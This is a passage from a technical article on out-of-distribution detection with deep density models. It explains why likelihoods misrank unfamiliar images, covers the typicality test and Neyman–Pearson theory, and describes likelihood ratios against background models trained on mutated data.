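# Likelihood ratios against a background or reference model for out-of-distribution detection

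## Density models and why they misjudge unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and all others are OOD. One family of methods scores an input with a likelihood ratio, which compares its probability under a model of the training data with its probability under a reference model. These methods exist because the simpler approach, using the training-data model alone, often gives unfamiliar inputs higher probabilities than the data the model learned from.

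A classifier has to put every input into one of the classes it knows, so a separate detector is useful for flagging inputs that belong to none of them. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that identify bacteria from short fragments of DNA. It cites estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. A classifier will assign a fragment from an unknown bacterium to a familiar class, possibly with high confidence, and this error could be harmful in a medical diagnosis.

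### Density models and the threshold

A density model is a function p(x) that gives every possible input a non-negative number, with a total of one over all inputs. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training examples as probable as possible. Because the total is fixed, raising the probability of some inputs lowers the total left for the rest. The logarithm, log p(x), is the log-likelihood of x.

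To detect OOD inputs, one computes log p(x) for some held-out in-distribution data, picks a threshold that, say, 95 per cent of it exceeds, and flags any later input that falls below. This needs no class labels and no examples of OOD inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) extends a 1994 argument of Christopher Bishop's to prove that no score ranks inputs better than log p(x) if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. Photographs of house numbers are not spread uniformly over the space of images, so the proof guarantees little for the cases below.

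Most of the experiments use one of three kinds of density model. PixelCNN++ is autoregressive: it takes the values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each from those before it, so that the log-likelihood is a sum of one term per value,

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1}).

Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. Training makes these vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood of x is the Gaussian log-density of z plus log |det ∂f/∂x|, which corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each image as generated from a set of hidden variables. Computing the exact likelihood requires integrating over all values of those variables, so a VAE usually provides only a lower bound on it.

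### Datasets, measures and signs

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, trucks and horses. SVHN consists of house numbers from Google Street View. Images in both are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values per image. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which experimenters usually shrink to the same size. The direction of resizing matters. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites a detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA almost perfectly when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but performed at chance when they shrank the larger ones. Fashion-MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of clothing and MNIST of handwritten digits, both 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-100, a sister dataset to CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories, is the standard example of near-OOD data, meaning OOD data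 that closely resembles the training data.

Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of values in the input. A lower figure means the model assigns the image a higher probability. A model that treats all 256 levels of a pixel value as equally likely scores 8 bits per dimension. Compressed files can be measured in the same unit by dividing their size in bits by the number of values in the original input.

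AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks the in-distribution input as more anomalous.

Scores need a fixed sign as well. Write p_in for the model of the in-distribution data and p_ref for whatever reference density a method compares it with. The log-likelihood ratio is then

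LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_ref(x),

and a low value marks x as OOD, just as a low log p_in(x) does for the plain threshold. Two scores run the other way, with high values for OOD inputs: the typicality distance described below and the complexity score of Serrà and colleagues (2020).

### The failure

Ren and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.20 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images and 2.15 on SVHN. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,200 bits, so a typical SVHN image is about 2^3,200 times as probable under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 image. The AUROC for detecting SVHN by likelihood, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.095. A PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST did about as badly, with 2.92 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST, 1.64 on MNIST digits and an AUROC of 0.089. On DNA, the likelihood from a recurrent network did better but was still poor,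 with an AUROC of 0.626 for detecting unfamiliar bacteria.

Two groups had reported the reversal in October 2018. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that flows, VAEs and PixelCNNs trained on CIFAR-10 all failed to distinguish it from SVHN. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, also found that likelihood models give large likelihoods to samples from other datasets. They proposed training several models and subtracting the variance of the log-likelihoods from their mean, expecting the models to disagree more about OOD inputs. This method has not worked well in later tests. With five models, Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.146 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 and saw hardly any difference in variance between the two datasets.

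Newer density models still have this problem. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching, a 2020s technique in which a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to images. Following the field backwards from an image gives the image's likelihood. Their model of CIFAR-10 scored 0.105 against SVHN, almost the same as the 2019 figure for PixelCNN++. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) also treats this reversal as an open problem for flows.

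Could one simply turn the score upside down? The AUROC figures from Bomatter and colleagues for single images rule that out. (The last column belongs to the typicality test, discussed below.)

| Trained on | Tested against | Log-likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 |
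| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |

Likelihood detects unfamiliar inputs very well when the model was trained on images of house numbers, but very badly when house numbers are the unfamiliar inputs. Reversing the score would only swap the successes and the failures, and nobody knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will appear.

Some evidence suggests that the problem comes from modelling pixels. A density depends on the coordinates used to express the data, and even a simple rescaling can turn a dense region into a sparse one. Järve and colleagues therefore fitted a diffusion model, a recent type of density model, to the internal features that a trained classifier computes from each image. Using its likelihood to detect OOD inputs scored 0.869 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD pair, and 0.731 with the two datasets swapped. The comparison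 with pixel models isn't quite fair, because the classifier had learned its features from class labels.

### Typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues' original paper proposed that SVHN receives higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 because its pixels vary less, an argument based on approximating the log-density around a central point. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports an experiment that is strong evidence against this. Adding faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, enough to shift a pixel by one or two grey levels out of 256, pushed their likelihoods under Glow below those of CIFAR-10. Yet their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. SVHN's higher likelihood evidently depends on very fine-grained properties of the images.

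A different explanation leads to the main rival of the ratio methods. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued that high density is the wrong thing to look for. The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is e^1,536 times as high at the mean as at a distance of √3,072, or about 55. Yet practically every sample lies near that distance, because the region around the mean has so little volume. An input at the mean would therefore have a high likelihood but be nothing like a sample. The region where samples do fall is called the typical set. Consistent with this explanation, they noted that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything resembling a house number.

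Their test accordingly asks whether a likelihood is usual, where the plain threshold asks whether it is high. For a batch of M inputs it computes

| (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of size M from held-out data and took the value that 99 per cent of them stayed under. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of SVHN batches of two and every batch of ten, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

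Much of the typicality test's success comes from using batches. Averaging over ten images smooths out the differences between them, which makes a modest shift in mean likelihood easier to detect. A single image allows no averaging, and the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images vary widely, so the results in the last column of the table are mixed. The score of 0.790 against SVHN is a great improvement on 0.105, but 0.421 against CelebA is worse than chance. In the SVHN experiment, Bomatter and colleagues found that the images with the most extreme typicality scores were in-distribution CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

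Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same dependence on batch size in probabilistic circuits, which are models composed of sums and products of simple distributions. On tabular data, the typicality test caught 11.9 per cent of single OOD inputs and 85.1 per cent of OOD batches of 1,000. The batch figure is misleading because the test also flagged 75.3 per cent of in-distribution batches of that size, against a target of 5 per cent. Large batches expose small errors in the fitted model as well as OOD inputs. The figure for single inputs is probably too low, since the test was given only as many reference samples as the batch contained, in this case one. The test did better on MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, catching 62.4 per cent of single OOD inputs and 94.4 per cent of batches of ten.

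The test uses only an input's likelihood, so larger batches do not help when two datasets have the same likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues found such a case themselves. Under a Glow trained on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of CelebA and both CIFAR collections peaked at nearly the same value, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR images while accepting the faces. With their CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images each. The typicality theory is also disputed. Choi and colleagues had considered typicality and decided that it was not a crucial factor, and according to Bomatter and colleagues, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the failures to errors in the fitted models.

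The ratio methods keep the likelihood but try to remove the part of it that has little to do with where x came from. Their inventors disagree about what that part is. Ren and colleagues hold that background statistics, such as the share of empty pixels in an image, outweigh the patterns specific to the training data. Serrà and colleagues attribute the problem to input complexity, because simple images, which compress into small PNG files, receive high likelihoods even when they are OOD. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) argue that low-level features common to all natural images, such as smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels, account for most of the likelihood whatever the picture shows.

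## What a likelihood ratio against a reference density tests

Ren, Serrà, Schirrmeister and their colleagues disagree about what to remove from the likelihood, but they all score inputs by the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). The LLR can be read as a difference in file sizes. A model that gives an image probability p(x) can compress it to about −log₂ p(x) bits, so the LLR in base 2 is the number of bits that the in-distribution model saves over the reference. A large saving suggests that x resembles the training data. How well this test works depends on the reference, and statistics has an exact answer for the simplest case, in which outliers come from a single known distribution.

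### The best test between two known distributions

Suppose that an input x comes from one of two sources with known densities. It is an inlier if it comes from p, the true density of the in-distribution data, and an outlier if it comes from r. A test flags some inputs as outliers. Its false-alarm rate is the fraction of inliers it flags, and its detection rate is the fraction of outliers it flags. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging x whenever p(x)/r(x) is below a threshold gives the highest detection rate of any test with the same false-alarm rate.

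The idea behind the proof is that flagging a small region of inputs raises the false alarm rate by the region's probability under p and the detection rate by its probability under r. With a fixed limit on the false alarm rate, a detector therefore detects the most by flagging the regions where p/r is lowest, since these add the most detections per false alarm. Because this holds for every limit, the ratio also achieves the highest possible AUROC.

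Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reach the same score through Bayes' rule. If a fraction α of all inputs are outliers, then

P(outlier | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · p(x)/r(x)).

The probability that x is an outlier depends on x only through the ratio r(x)/p(x). The base rate α affects where to put the threshold but not how inputs rank. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, x is more likely than not to be an outlier when r(x) exceeds 99 p(x).

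A real detector uses p_in for p and p_ref for r. Training data for p_in are plentiful, but nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. If p_in is accurate, the LLR is the best possible test for outliers that follow p_ref, but the lemma guarantees nothing about other outliers.

The likelihood ratio test extends to several kinds of outlier if we assign them weights. Suppose outliers come from densities r_1, …, r_k with weights w_1, …, w_k, and let p_ref be the mixture Σ w_i r_i. A test's detection rate against the mixture is the weighted average of its detection rates against the components. The ratio to the mixture therefore has the best weighted average detection rate, though it may do badly on a component with a small weight.

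### Plain likelihood as a special case

If p_ref is uniform, every input has the same reference density c, so LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log c ranks inputs exactly as log p_in(x) does. Thresholding the likelihood is therefore the same as a likelihood ratio test against a uniform reference. Zhang and Wischik trace this observation to Bishop's 1994 paper. It explains why, in the proof by Järve and colleagues, likelihood is the best score when outliers are uniform.

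For the images in most of these experiments, a uniform reference gives a code length of 8 bits per dimension, and its samples look like coloured static. The PixelCNN++ that Ren and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 uses 4.80 fewer bits per dimension than this reference on CIFAR-10 and 5.85 fewer on SVHN. A likelihood threshold distinguishes photographs from static well, but by this measure the house numbers in SVHN are even less like static than the CIFAR-10 photographs are.

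Järve and colleagues also show, more generally, that a threshold on p is optimal whenever r(x)/p(x) depends only on p(x) and falls as p(x) rises. Outliers need not be uniform, but r must be equal at any two points where p is equal. The condition holds, for example, when a wide Gaussian cloud of outliers is centred on a narrower cloud of inliers.

What counts as uniform depends on the coordinates. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then the square of brightness is not. In general, if f is a smooth invertible map, the density of f(x) in the new coordinates is

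p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant is the same correction for stretching as in Glow. It also divides p_ref(x), so it cancels in the ratio, and the LLR of an input is therefore the same in any coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an invertible change of coordinates can make a single density rank inputs in any order without losing any information about them. For any strictly positive density p on a convex space, and any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, they construct an invertible map f under which the density at f(x) equals s(x). The map changes only the last coordinate, which it stretches or squeezes at a rate of p/s. The argument assumes a perfect model, so better training does not help. Fixing the overall distribution in advance, for instance by mapping the data to a standard Gaussian,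 does not help either. For any two points in two or more dimensions, there is an invertible map that keeps the whole distribution the same but swaps the densities of those points.

In their illustration with coloured pixels, about one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are close to black. The white pixels occupy such a small range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones. One pixel in ten thousand is dark grey, with about a tenth of that density. A threshold on the exact density and the typicality test therefore both flag the dark grey pixels, which most people would overlook, and accept the white ones.

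The ratio is invariant only for a fixed pair of densities, and a network retrained on transformed images will learn a somewhat different function. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, so the determinant does not arise, although Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of how to divide a space into discrete values is similarly arbitrary. They regard the reference as an explicit assumption about how anomalies are distributed. Using likelihood alone also involves such an assumption, but it is implicit in the choice of coordinates.

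### When the ratio works on average

A first test of how wrong the guess can be before the ratio fails is whether inliers still score higher on average than outliers. The gap between the two mean scores depends on two standard quantities. The entropy H(p) is the average of −log p(x) over draws from p, and is higher for more varied data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(r‖p) is the average of log r(x) − log p(x) over draws from r. It measures how badly p fits data from r, and is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

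Assume for now that the model is exact, so that p_in = p. The mean of log p(x) is −H(p) for inliers and −H(r) − KL(r‖p) for outliers. For plain likelihood the gap is therefore

H(r) − H(p) + KL(r‖p).

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this decomposition to explain the reversal. If outliers are much less varied than inliers, the entropy difference can outweigh the divergence, in which case even a perfect model gives outliers the higher likelihood on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem judge that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN, and Fashion-MNIST higher entropy than MNIST, because the images are more complex. This is plausible, but they did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

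Subtracting log p_ref(x) changes both means. For inliers the mean score becomes KL(p‖p_ref). For outliers it is −H(r) − KL(r‖p) plus H(r) + KL(r‖p_ref), and the entropy cancels. The gap is

KL(p‖p_ref) + KL(r‖p) − KL(r‖p_ref).

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this cancellation is why ratio methods succeed. They add that the reference should fit outliers at least roughly as well as inliers. This condition is stricter than the formula requires, because the gap stays positive as long as KL(r‖p_ref) is less than KL(p‖p_ref) + KL(r‖p). The reference can therefore fit outliers somewhat worse than inliers if p also fits outliers badly.

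The entropies cancel in the general formula, but they can return through the reference terms. With a uniform reference on a space of volume V, KL(p‖p_ref) is log V − H(p) and KL(r‖p_ref) is log V − H(r), and substituting these gives the formula for plain likelihood again. The protection against simple outliers comes from a reference that fits them well, not from the division itself. If p_ref = r, the gap in expected score between p and r is KL(p‖r) + KL(r‖p), which is positive whenever the two sources differ. If p_ref = p, the score is zero for every input.

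Trained models are not exact, but a similar formula holds for them:

[KL(p‖p_ref) − KL(p‖p_in)] − [KL(r‖p_ref) − KL(r‖p_in)].

Each bracket is the average amount by which the in-distribution model's log-likelihood exceeds the reference's, first for inliers and then for outliers. Detection works on average if this amount is greater for inliers.

A positive mean gap does not guarantee a high AUROC, since the scores may vary so much that they overlap. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, to account for this variation. If the mean scores differ by μ, and the difference between the scores of a random inlier and a random outlier has variance σ², then at least 1 − σ²/μ² of such pairs are ordered the same way as the means. In high dimensions this bound is often close to one, so if the mean gap has the wrong sign, the detector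 can rank almost every pair in the wrong order.

### A worked example with Gaussians

Let inliers follow N(0, I) in D dimensions, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and let outliers follow N(0, 0.25 I). The outliers form a smaller cloud inside the inlier cloud. Zhang and Wischik use a one-dimensional version of this set-up to argue that probability theory predicts the reversal, so it needs no explanation specific to deep learning.

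The log-likelihood of x under the inlier density is −(D/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2, which is highest at the centre. The average of ‖x‖² is D for inliers and 0.25D for outliers, so the mean log-likelihood is 0.375D higher for outliers. At D = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, Chebyshev's inequality implies that a random outlier has a higher likelihood than a random inlier in at least 99.8 per cent of pairs. The AUROC is therefore practically zero, even though the model is perfect.

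The table gives mean scores, divided by D, for plain likelihood and for ratios to three references. It also includes a second kind of outlier, the wide cloud N(0, 4I). Detection requires inliers to score higher than outliers.

| Reference | Inliers, N(0, I) | Narrow outliers, N(0, 0.25 I) | Wide outliers, N(0, 4I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (log p) | −1.419 | −1.044 | −2.919 |
| N(0, 4I) | 0.318 | 0.599 | −0.807 |
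| N(0, 0.25 I) | 0.807 | −0.318 | 5.307 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.318 | −0.318 | −0.807 |

With the wide reference, the score is 0.693D − 0.375‖x‖². Like log p, it falls as ‖x‖ grows, so it ranks inputs in the same order and also fails on narrow outliers. The second model therefore doesn't improve detection. With the narrow reference, the score is −0.693D + 1.5‖x‖², which reverses the order. It detects the narrow outliers, as expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but gives the wide ones far higher scores than the inliers.

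The equal mixture detects both kinds of outlier. Its density at any point is close to half that of the component with the highest density there, so the mixture's score is close to the lower of the two single-reference scores. The difference is at most log 2, which is negligible when D is large. An input therefore passes only if it scores well against both references. The mixture also detects outliers from distributions that are not among its components. When D is large, samples from N(0, s I) score lower on average than the inliers for any variance s below 0.67 or above 1.

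The likelihood ratio fails between those values. Outliers from N(0, 0.74 I) have an average log-likelihood ratio of 0.416D, well above the inliers' 0.318D. In this range, the inlier density fits the outliers well, but neither component of the mixture does. Adding N(0, 0.74 I) to the mixture would fix the problem, but one would have to know about these outliers in advance.

### Is the ratio more than a repair?

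Zhang and Wischik conclude from the Neyman–Pearson argument that the ratio is a principled way to detect OOD inputs, and they object to calling it a fix for broken likelihoods. In their view, the published methods differ mainly in their stand-in for the outlier density, which may be a model of perturbed data, a lossless compressor or a model of a broader dataset.

They extend the scheme even to detectors that use no density model, such as the entropy H(y(x)) of a classifier's predicted class probabilities, for which the reference is proportional to e^{H(y(x))} p_in(x). The same step works for any score s(x) whose low values mark outliers. On a finite set of possible images, one can define p_ref(x) as proportional to p_in(x) e^{−s(x)}, and the LLR is then s(x) plus a constant. Every detector, good or bad, is therefore a likelihood ratio test against some reference, so having this form is not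 evidence that a detector works well.

The scheme is still useful because it makes a detector's assumptions explicit. In principle, one could draw samples from the implied reference and check whether they look like the expected outliers, although Zhang and Wischik know of nobody who has done so for the entropy score. But writing a method as a ratio does not show that its reference is good, and Zhang and Wischik leave open which references will work against many kinds of outlier. They suspect that real images from an auxiliary dataset do better than altered training images because the real images are closer to the test datasets. If so, a good benchmark result partly reflects how well the developers guessed the test set.

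### No test works against every outlier

The gap in the Gaussian mixture's coverage is an example of a general limitation. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that any score computed from the true density p performs at chance against some outlier distributions, as long as different inputs sometimes share a score. Moving probability among inputs that share a score produces a distribution that differs from p but has the same distribution of scores.

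They give an example in two dimensions with inliers from N(0, I). They make each outlier by drawing an inlier and flipping the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs. All the outliers lie in two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the origin have the same distribution as those of the inliers. Likelihood depends only on this distance, so it cannot distinguish outliers from inliers, and neither can the typicality test or any of the ratios in the table above. A ratio with the outliers' density as its reference would have an AUROC of 0.75, which is the best any test can do because half of the inliers lie in the same two quadrants.

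Real data can come close to this situation without anyone designing it, as with the faces and CIFAR photographs that the Glow model trained on CelebA could not distinguish. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores makes sense only for a stated family of outliers, and that the best reference depends on that family.

The theorem does not imply that a detector needs to know the outlier distribution itself. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies which weaker assumptions are enough for an algorithm that sees only in-distribution samples. Disjoint supports, meaning that no input can come from both distributions, are not enough by themselves. But given enough data, an algorithm can get as close to zero error as one likes if, in addition, either the supports are at least some known distance τ apart or one of the two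 densities is smooth in a specific sense.

When the supports are separated, the algorithm accepts every input within a distance τ of some training example, since no outlier can be that close, and rejects the rest. It does not use a reference density. Such guarantees are of limited help with images, because covering a region of a 3,072-dimensional space with small balls can take an astronomical number of examples. No fixed amount of data is enough unless the in-distribution data also lie within a region of known size.

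### Is the density model at fault?

The argument so far has assumed that the reversal can happen with a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues think that it does not happen with a perfect model on the usual image datasets. They argue that one would never expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. If so, every SVHN image has zero density under that distribution, KL(r‖p) is infinite, and the true likelihood separates the two datasets perfectly whatever their entropies. The high likelihoods of SVHN images must then be errors of the trained model.

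Yet a CIFAR-10 model never generates anything like a house number. Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to show that a tiny error can make outliers more probable than inliers even though the model rarely samples them. Suppose there are a million possible inliers, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible outliers. If a model moves 1 per cent of the probability from the inliers to the outliers and spreads it evenly, each outlier has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, and each inlier has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every outlier is now more probable than every inlier, but 99 per cent of the model's samples are still inliers, and the average log-likelihood of inliers has fallen by only about 0.01. With 100 possible outliers, the model needs to move only 0.01 per cent of the probability, and the log-likelihood falls by 0.0001. The mechanism requires outliers to occupy a small part of the input space.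 This is plausible for smooth images such as house numbers, since far fewer arrangements of pixels are smooth than textured.

Other evidence points to the models as the source of the failure. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels that are not specific to the training dataset, and that changing the architecture can bias them towards learning what the images depict. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ with an extra penalty for giving high likelihood to certain OOD images, and its likelihood on in-distribution data remained high. So this kind of network can represent a density without the failure, but ordinary training does not produce one.

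Le Lan and Dinh doubt the premise of disjoint supports. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to a dataset makes its density positive everywhere, and they see no general reason to assume that anomalies have zero probability under the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption is untestable, but they do answer the argument from coordinates. An input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can rank it above an inlier.

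They also argue that overlapping supports would have two implausible consequences. No test could separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly, and a wrong model might detect outliers better than the true one. To demonstrate the second consequence, they took a Glow pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and treated its density as the true one. They drew 40,000 samples from it to train a second Glow, which they stopped after 50 epochs. The second model fitted the samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

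Neither consequence is a strong objection. In the Gaussian example the supports overlap everywhere, so separation can't be perfect in principle, but at D = 3,072 a threshold of 1,200 on ‖x‖² lies more than 20 standard deviations from each group's mean, so errors are negligible in practice. A wrong model can outperform the true density p because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is p/r, and a model distorted in the direction of p/r will be closer to that score than p is.

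In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) instead explain the reversal using the typical set. Zhang and colleagues reply that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. For 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time, the typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads but excludes the most probable sequence, which is 100 heads. Swapping that sequence for one of the typical ones gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem think that entropy explains the pattern of failures, but they accept that if the supports are disjoint, the finite likelihoods of OOD images show that poor model fit is part of the problem.

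The dispute matters for ratio methods because it changes the purpose of the reference. If the supports are disjoint and p_in is exact, likelihood alone separates inliers from outliers perfectly, so a reference adds nothing. With disjoint supports, a reference can therefore help only if p_in is wrong, and it does so when p_ref is wrong in a similar way. For example, if both networks overrate smooth images by about the same factor, dividing one density by the other largely removes that factor. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not cover this use because it concerns true densities. A reference chosen to share the errors of p_in may be quite different from one chosen to resemble the outliers.

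### Does likelihood measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most of the field's scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. They mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane with great confidence, because confidence reflects how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another.

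They also criticise density models. The goal is to estimate the probability that x is OOD, which by Bayes' rule rises with p(x | OOD)/p(x), and in general p(x) alone gives no information about this ratio. In their example, inliers come from N(0, 1), outliers come from N(2, 1), and inputs are scored by their likelihood under N(μ, 1). The true model has μ = 0, but detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity, where the model fits the data infinitely badly. The AUROC is 0.855 for the true model and 0.921 in the limit. The true model does worse because it wrongly flags inliers far to the left, where outliers hardly ever occur.

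They saw the same tension in their experiments. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the internal features of an image classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by simplifying the covariances. Each simplification improved detection of unfamiliar object categories. Among normalizing flows of various sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10. These results give less reason to expect that more accurate density models will solve the problem by themselves. They do not refute Zhang and colleagues, whose counting example shows that the errors that matter for detection barely change the average likelihood on inliers.

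This objection largely does not apply to the LLR, which has the form Li and colleagues ask for. In their one-dimensional example, the ratio of N(0, 1) to N(2, 1) reaches 0.921 with the true model unchanged. They cite earlier ratio methods but do not test them. Their criticism applies instead to the choice of reference, which has to represent p(x | OOD).

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on two CIFAR-100 categories, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as its training examples. The classifier correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. A classifier of this kind estimates the same probability as a likelihood ratio does, so a reference density trained on cups and skyscrapers would probably have the same trouble. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic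 to collect representative outliers in advance for many applications, such as self-driving cars, where each unfamiliar situation is different.

A ratio can work without an exact description of the outliers, however. By the mean-gap formula, the reference only has to fit them well enough that the in-distribution model's average log-likelihood advantage over it is smaller on outliers than on inliers. The Gaussian mixture detected clouds of nearly every size, although it contained only two sizes. It failed only on some outliers with variances slightly below that of the inliers, which correspond to near-OOD images.

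## Background models trained on perturbed data

Ren and colleagues make a reference density without collecting outliers. They randomly scramble part of the training data, train a second density model (the "background model") on the scrambled copies, and subtract its log-likelihood from that of the original model. Scrambling is meant to erase the patterns specific to the training data but preserve the background statistics.

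### Background and semantic parts

The method assumes that each position d in an input x = (x_1, …, x_D) has a hidden label z_d that marks it as background or semantic. The background positions, x_B, follow statistics that hold across a population of inputs, while the semantic positions, x_S, contain patterns specific to the in-distribution data. In a picture of a shirt, the empty area around the shirt is background and the shirt is semantic. In text, very common words such as "the" are background. In a genome, the semantic part consists of motifs, short recurring patterns that often have a biological function.

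If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product, p_in(x) = p_in(x_B) · p_in(x_S), and the LLR splits into two brackets:

LLR(x) = [log p_in(x_B) − log p_ref(x_B)] + [log p_in(x_S) − log p_ref(x_S)].

If both models also fit the background equally well, the background bracket is zero and only the semantic bracket remains. That bracket is large for familiar inputs if p_in concentrates its probability on the patterns in the training data and p_ref spreads it more widely. Training p_ref on scrambled data should have this effect. The argument therefore has three premises: the parts are independent, both models fit the background equally well, and scrambling destroys only semantic patterns.

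Nobody has to work out which positions are background. In an autoregressive model, each log-likelihood is a sum with one term per position, so the ratio is too:

LLR(x) = Σ_d log [p_in(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1}) / p_ref(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})].

Positions that both models predict equally well add nothing to this sum.

### Training the background model

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train p_in on the in-distribution data.
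2. Perturb a copy of the data. Each position has a probability μ, called the mutation rate, of receiving a new value drawn at random from the alphabet. The alphabet is the four letters A, C, G and T for DNA, or the 256 possible levels for a pixel value.
3. Train p_ref on the perturbed copy, using the same architecture as p_in. Optionally, add an L2 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared network weights. This keeps the weights small and makes it harder for the network to learn fine detail.
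4. Compute the LLR of each new input, without perturbing it, and flag the input if the LLR is below a threshold.

Genetic mutation inspired the perturbation step. The main text describes replacing a character with one of the others, but the pseudocode draws from the whole alphabet, including the original character, so the effective rate of change is slightly below μ. For DNA, a μ of 0.2 changes only 15 per cent of the letters. Scoring takes twice as long as with a single model.

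The method can improve on plain likelihood only when μ is between 0 and 1. At μ = 0 the two models are the same and the LLR is always zero, while at μ = 1 the reference is uniform and the method reduces to plain likelihood. A very large λ has much the same effect as a large μ, because a network with tiny weights largely ignores the preceding values when it predicts the next one.

At intermediate mutation rates, random substitution destroys long patterns much faster than short ones. At a mutation rate of μ = 0.1, any given DNA letter survives with probability 0.925, so a three-letter pattern survives intact 79 per cent of the time and a twenty-letter motif only 21 per cent. The background model can still learn how often each letter and short pattern occurs, but most long motifs are gone, which is roughly what the premise requires for DNA.

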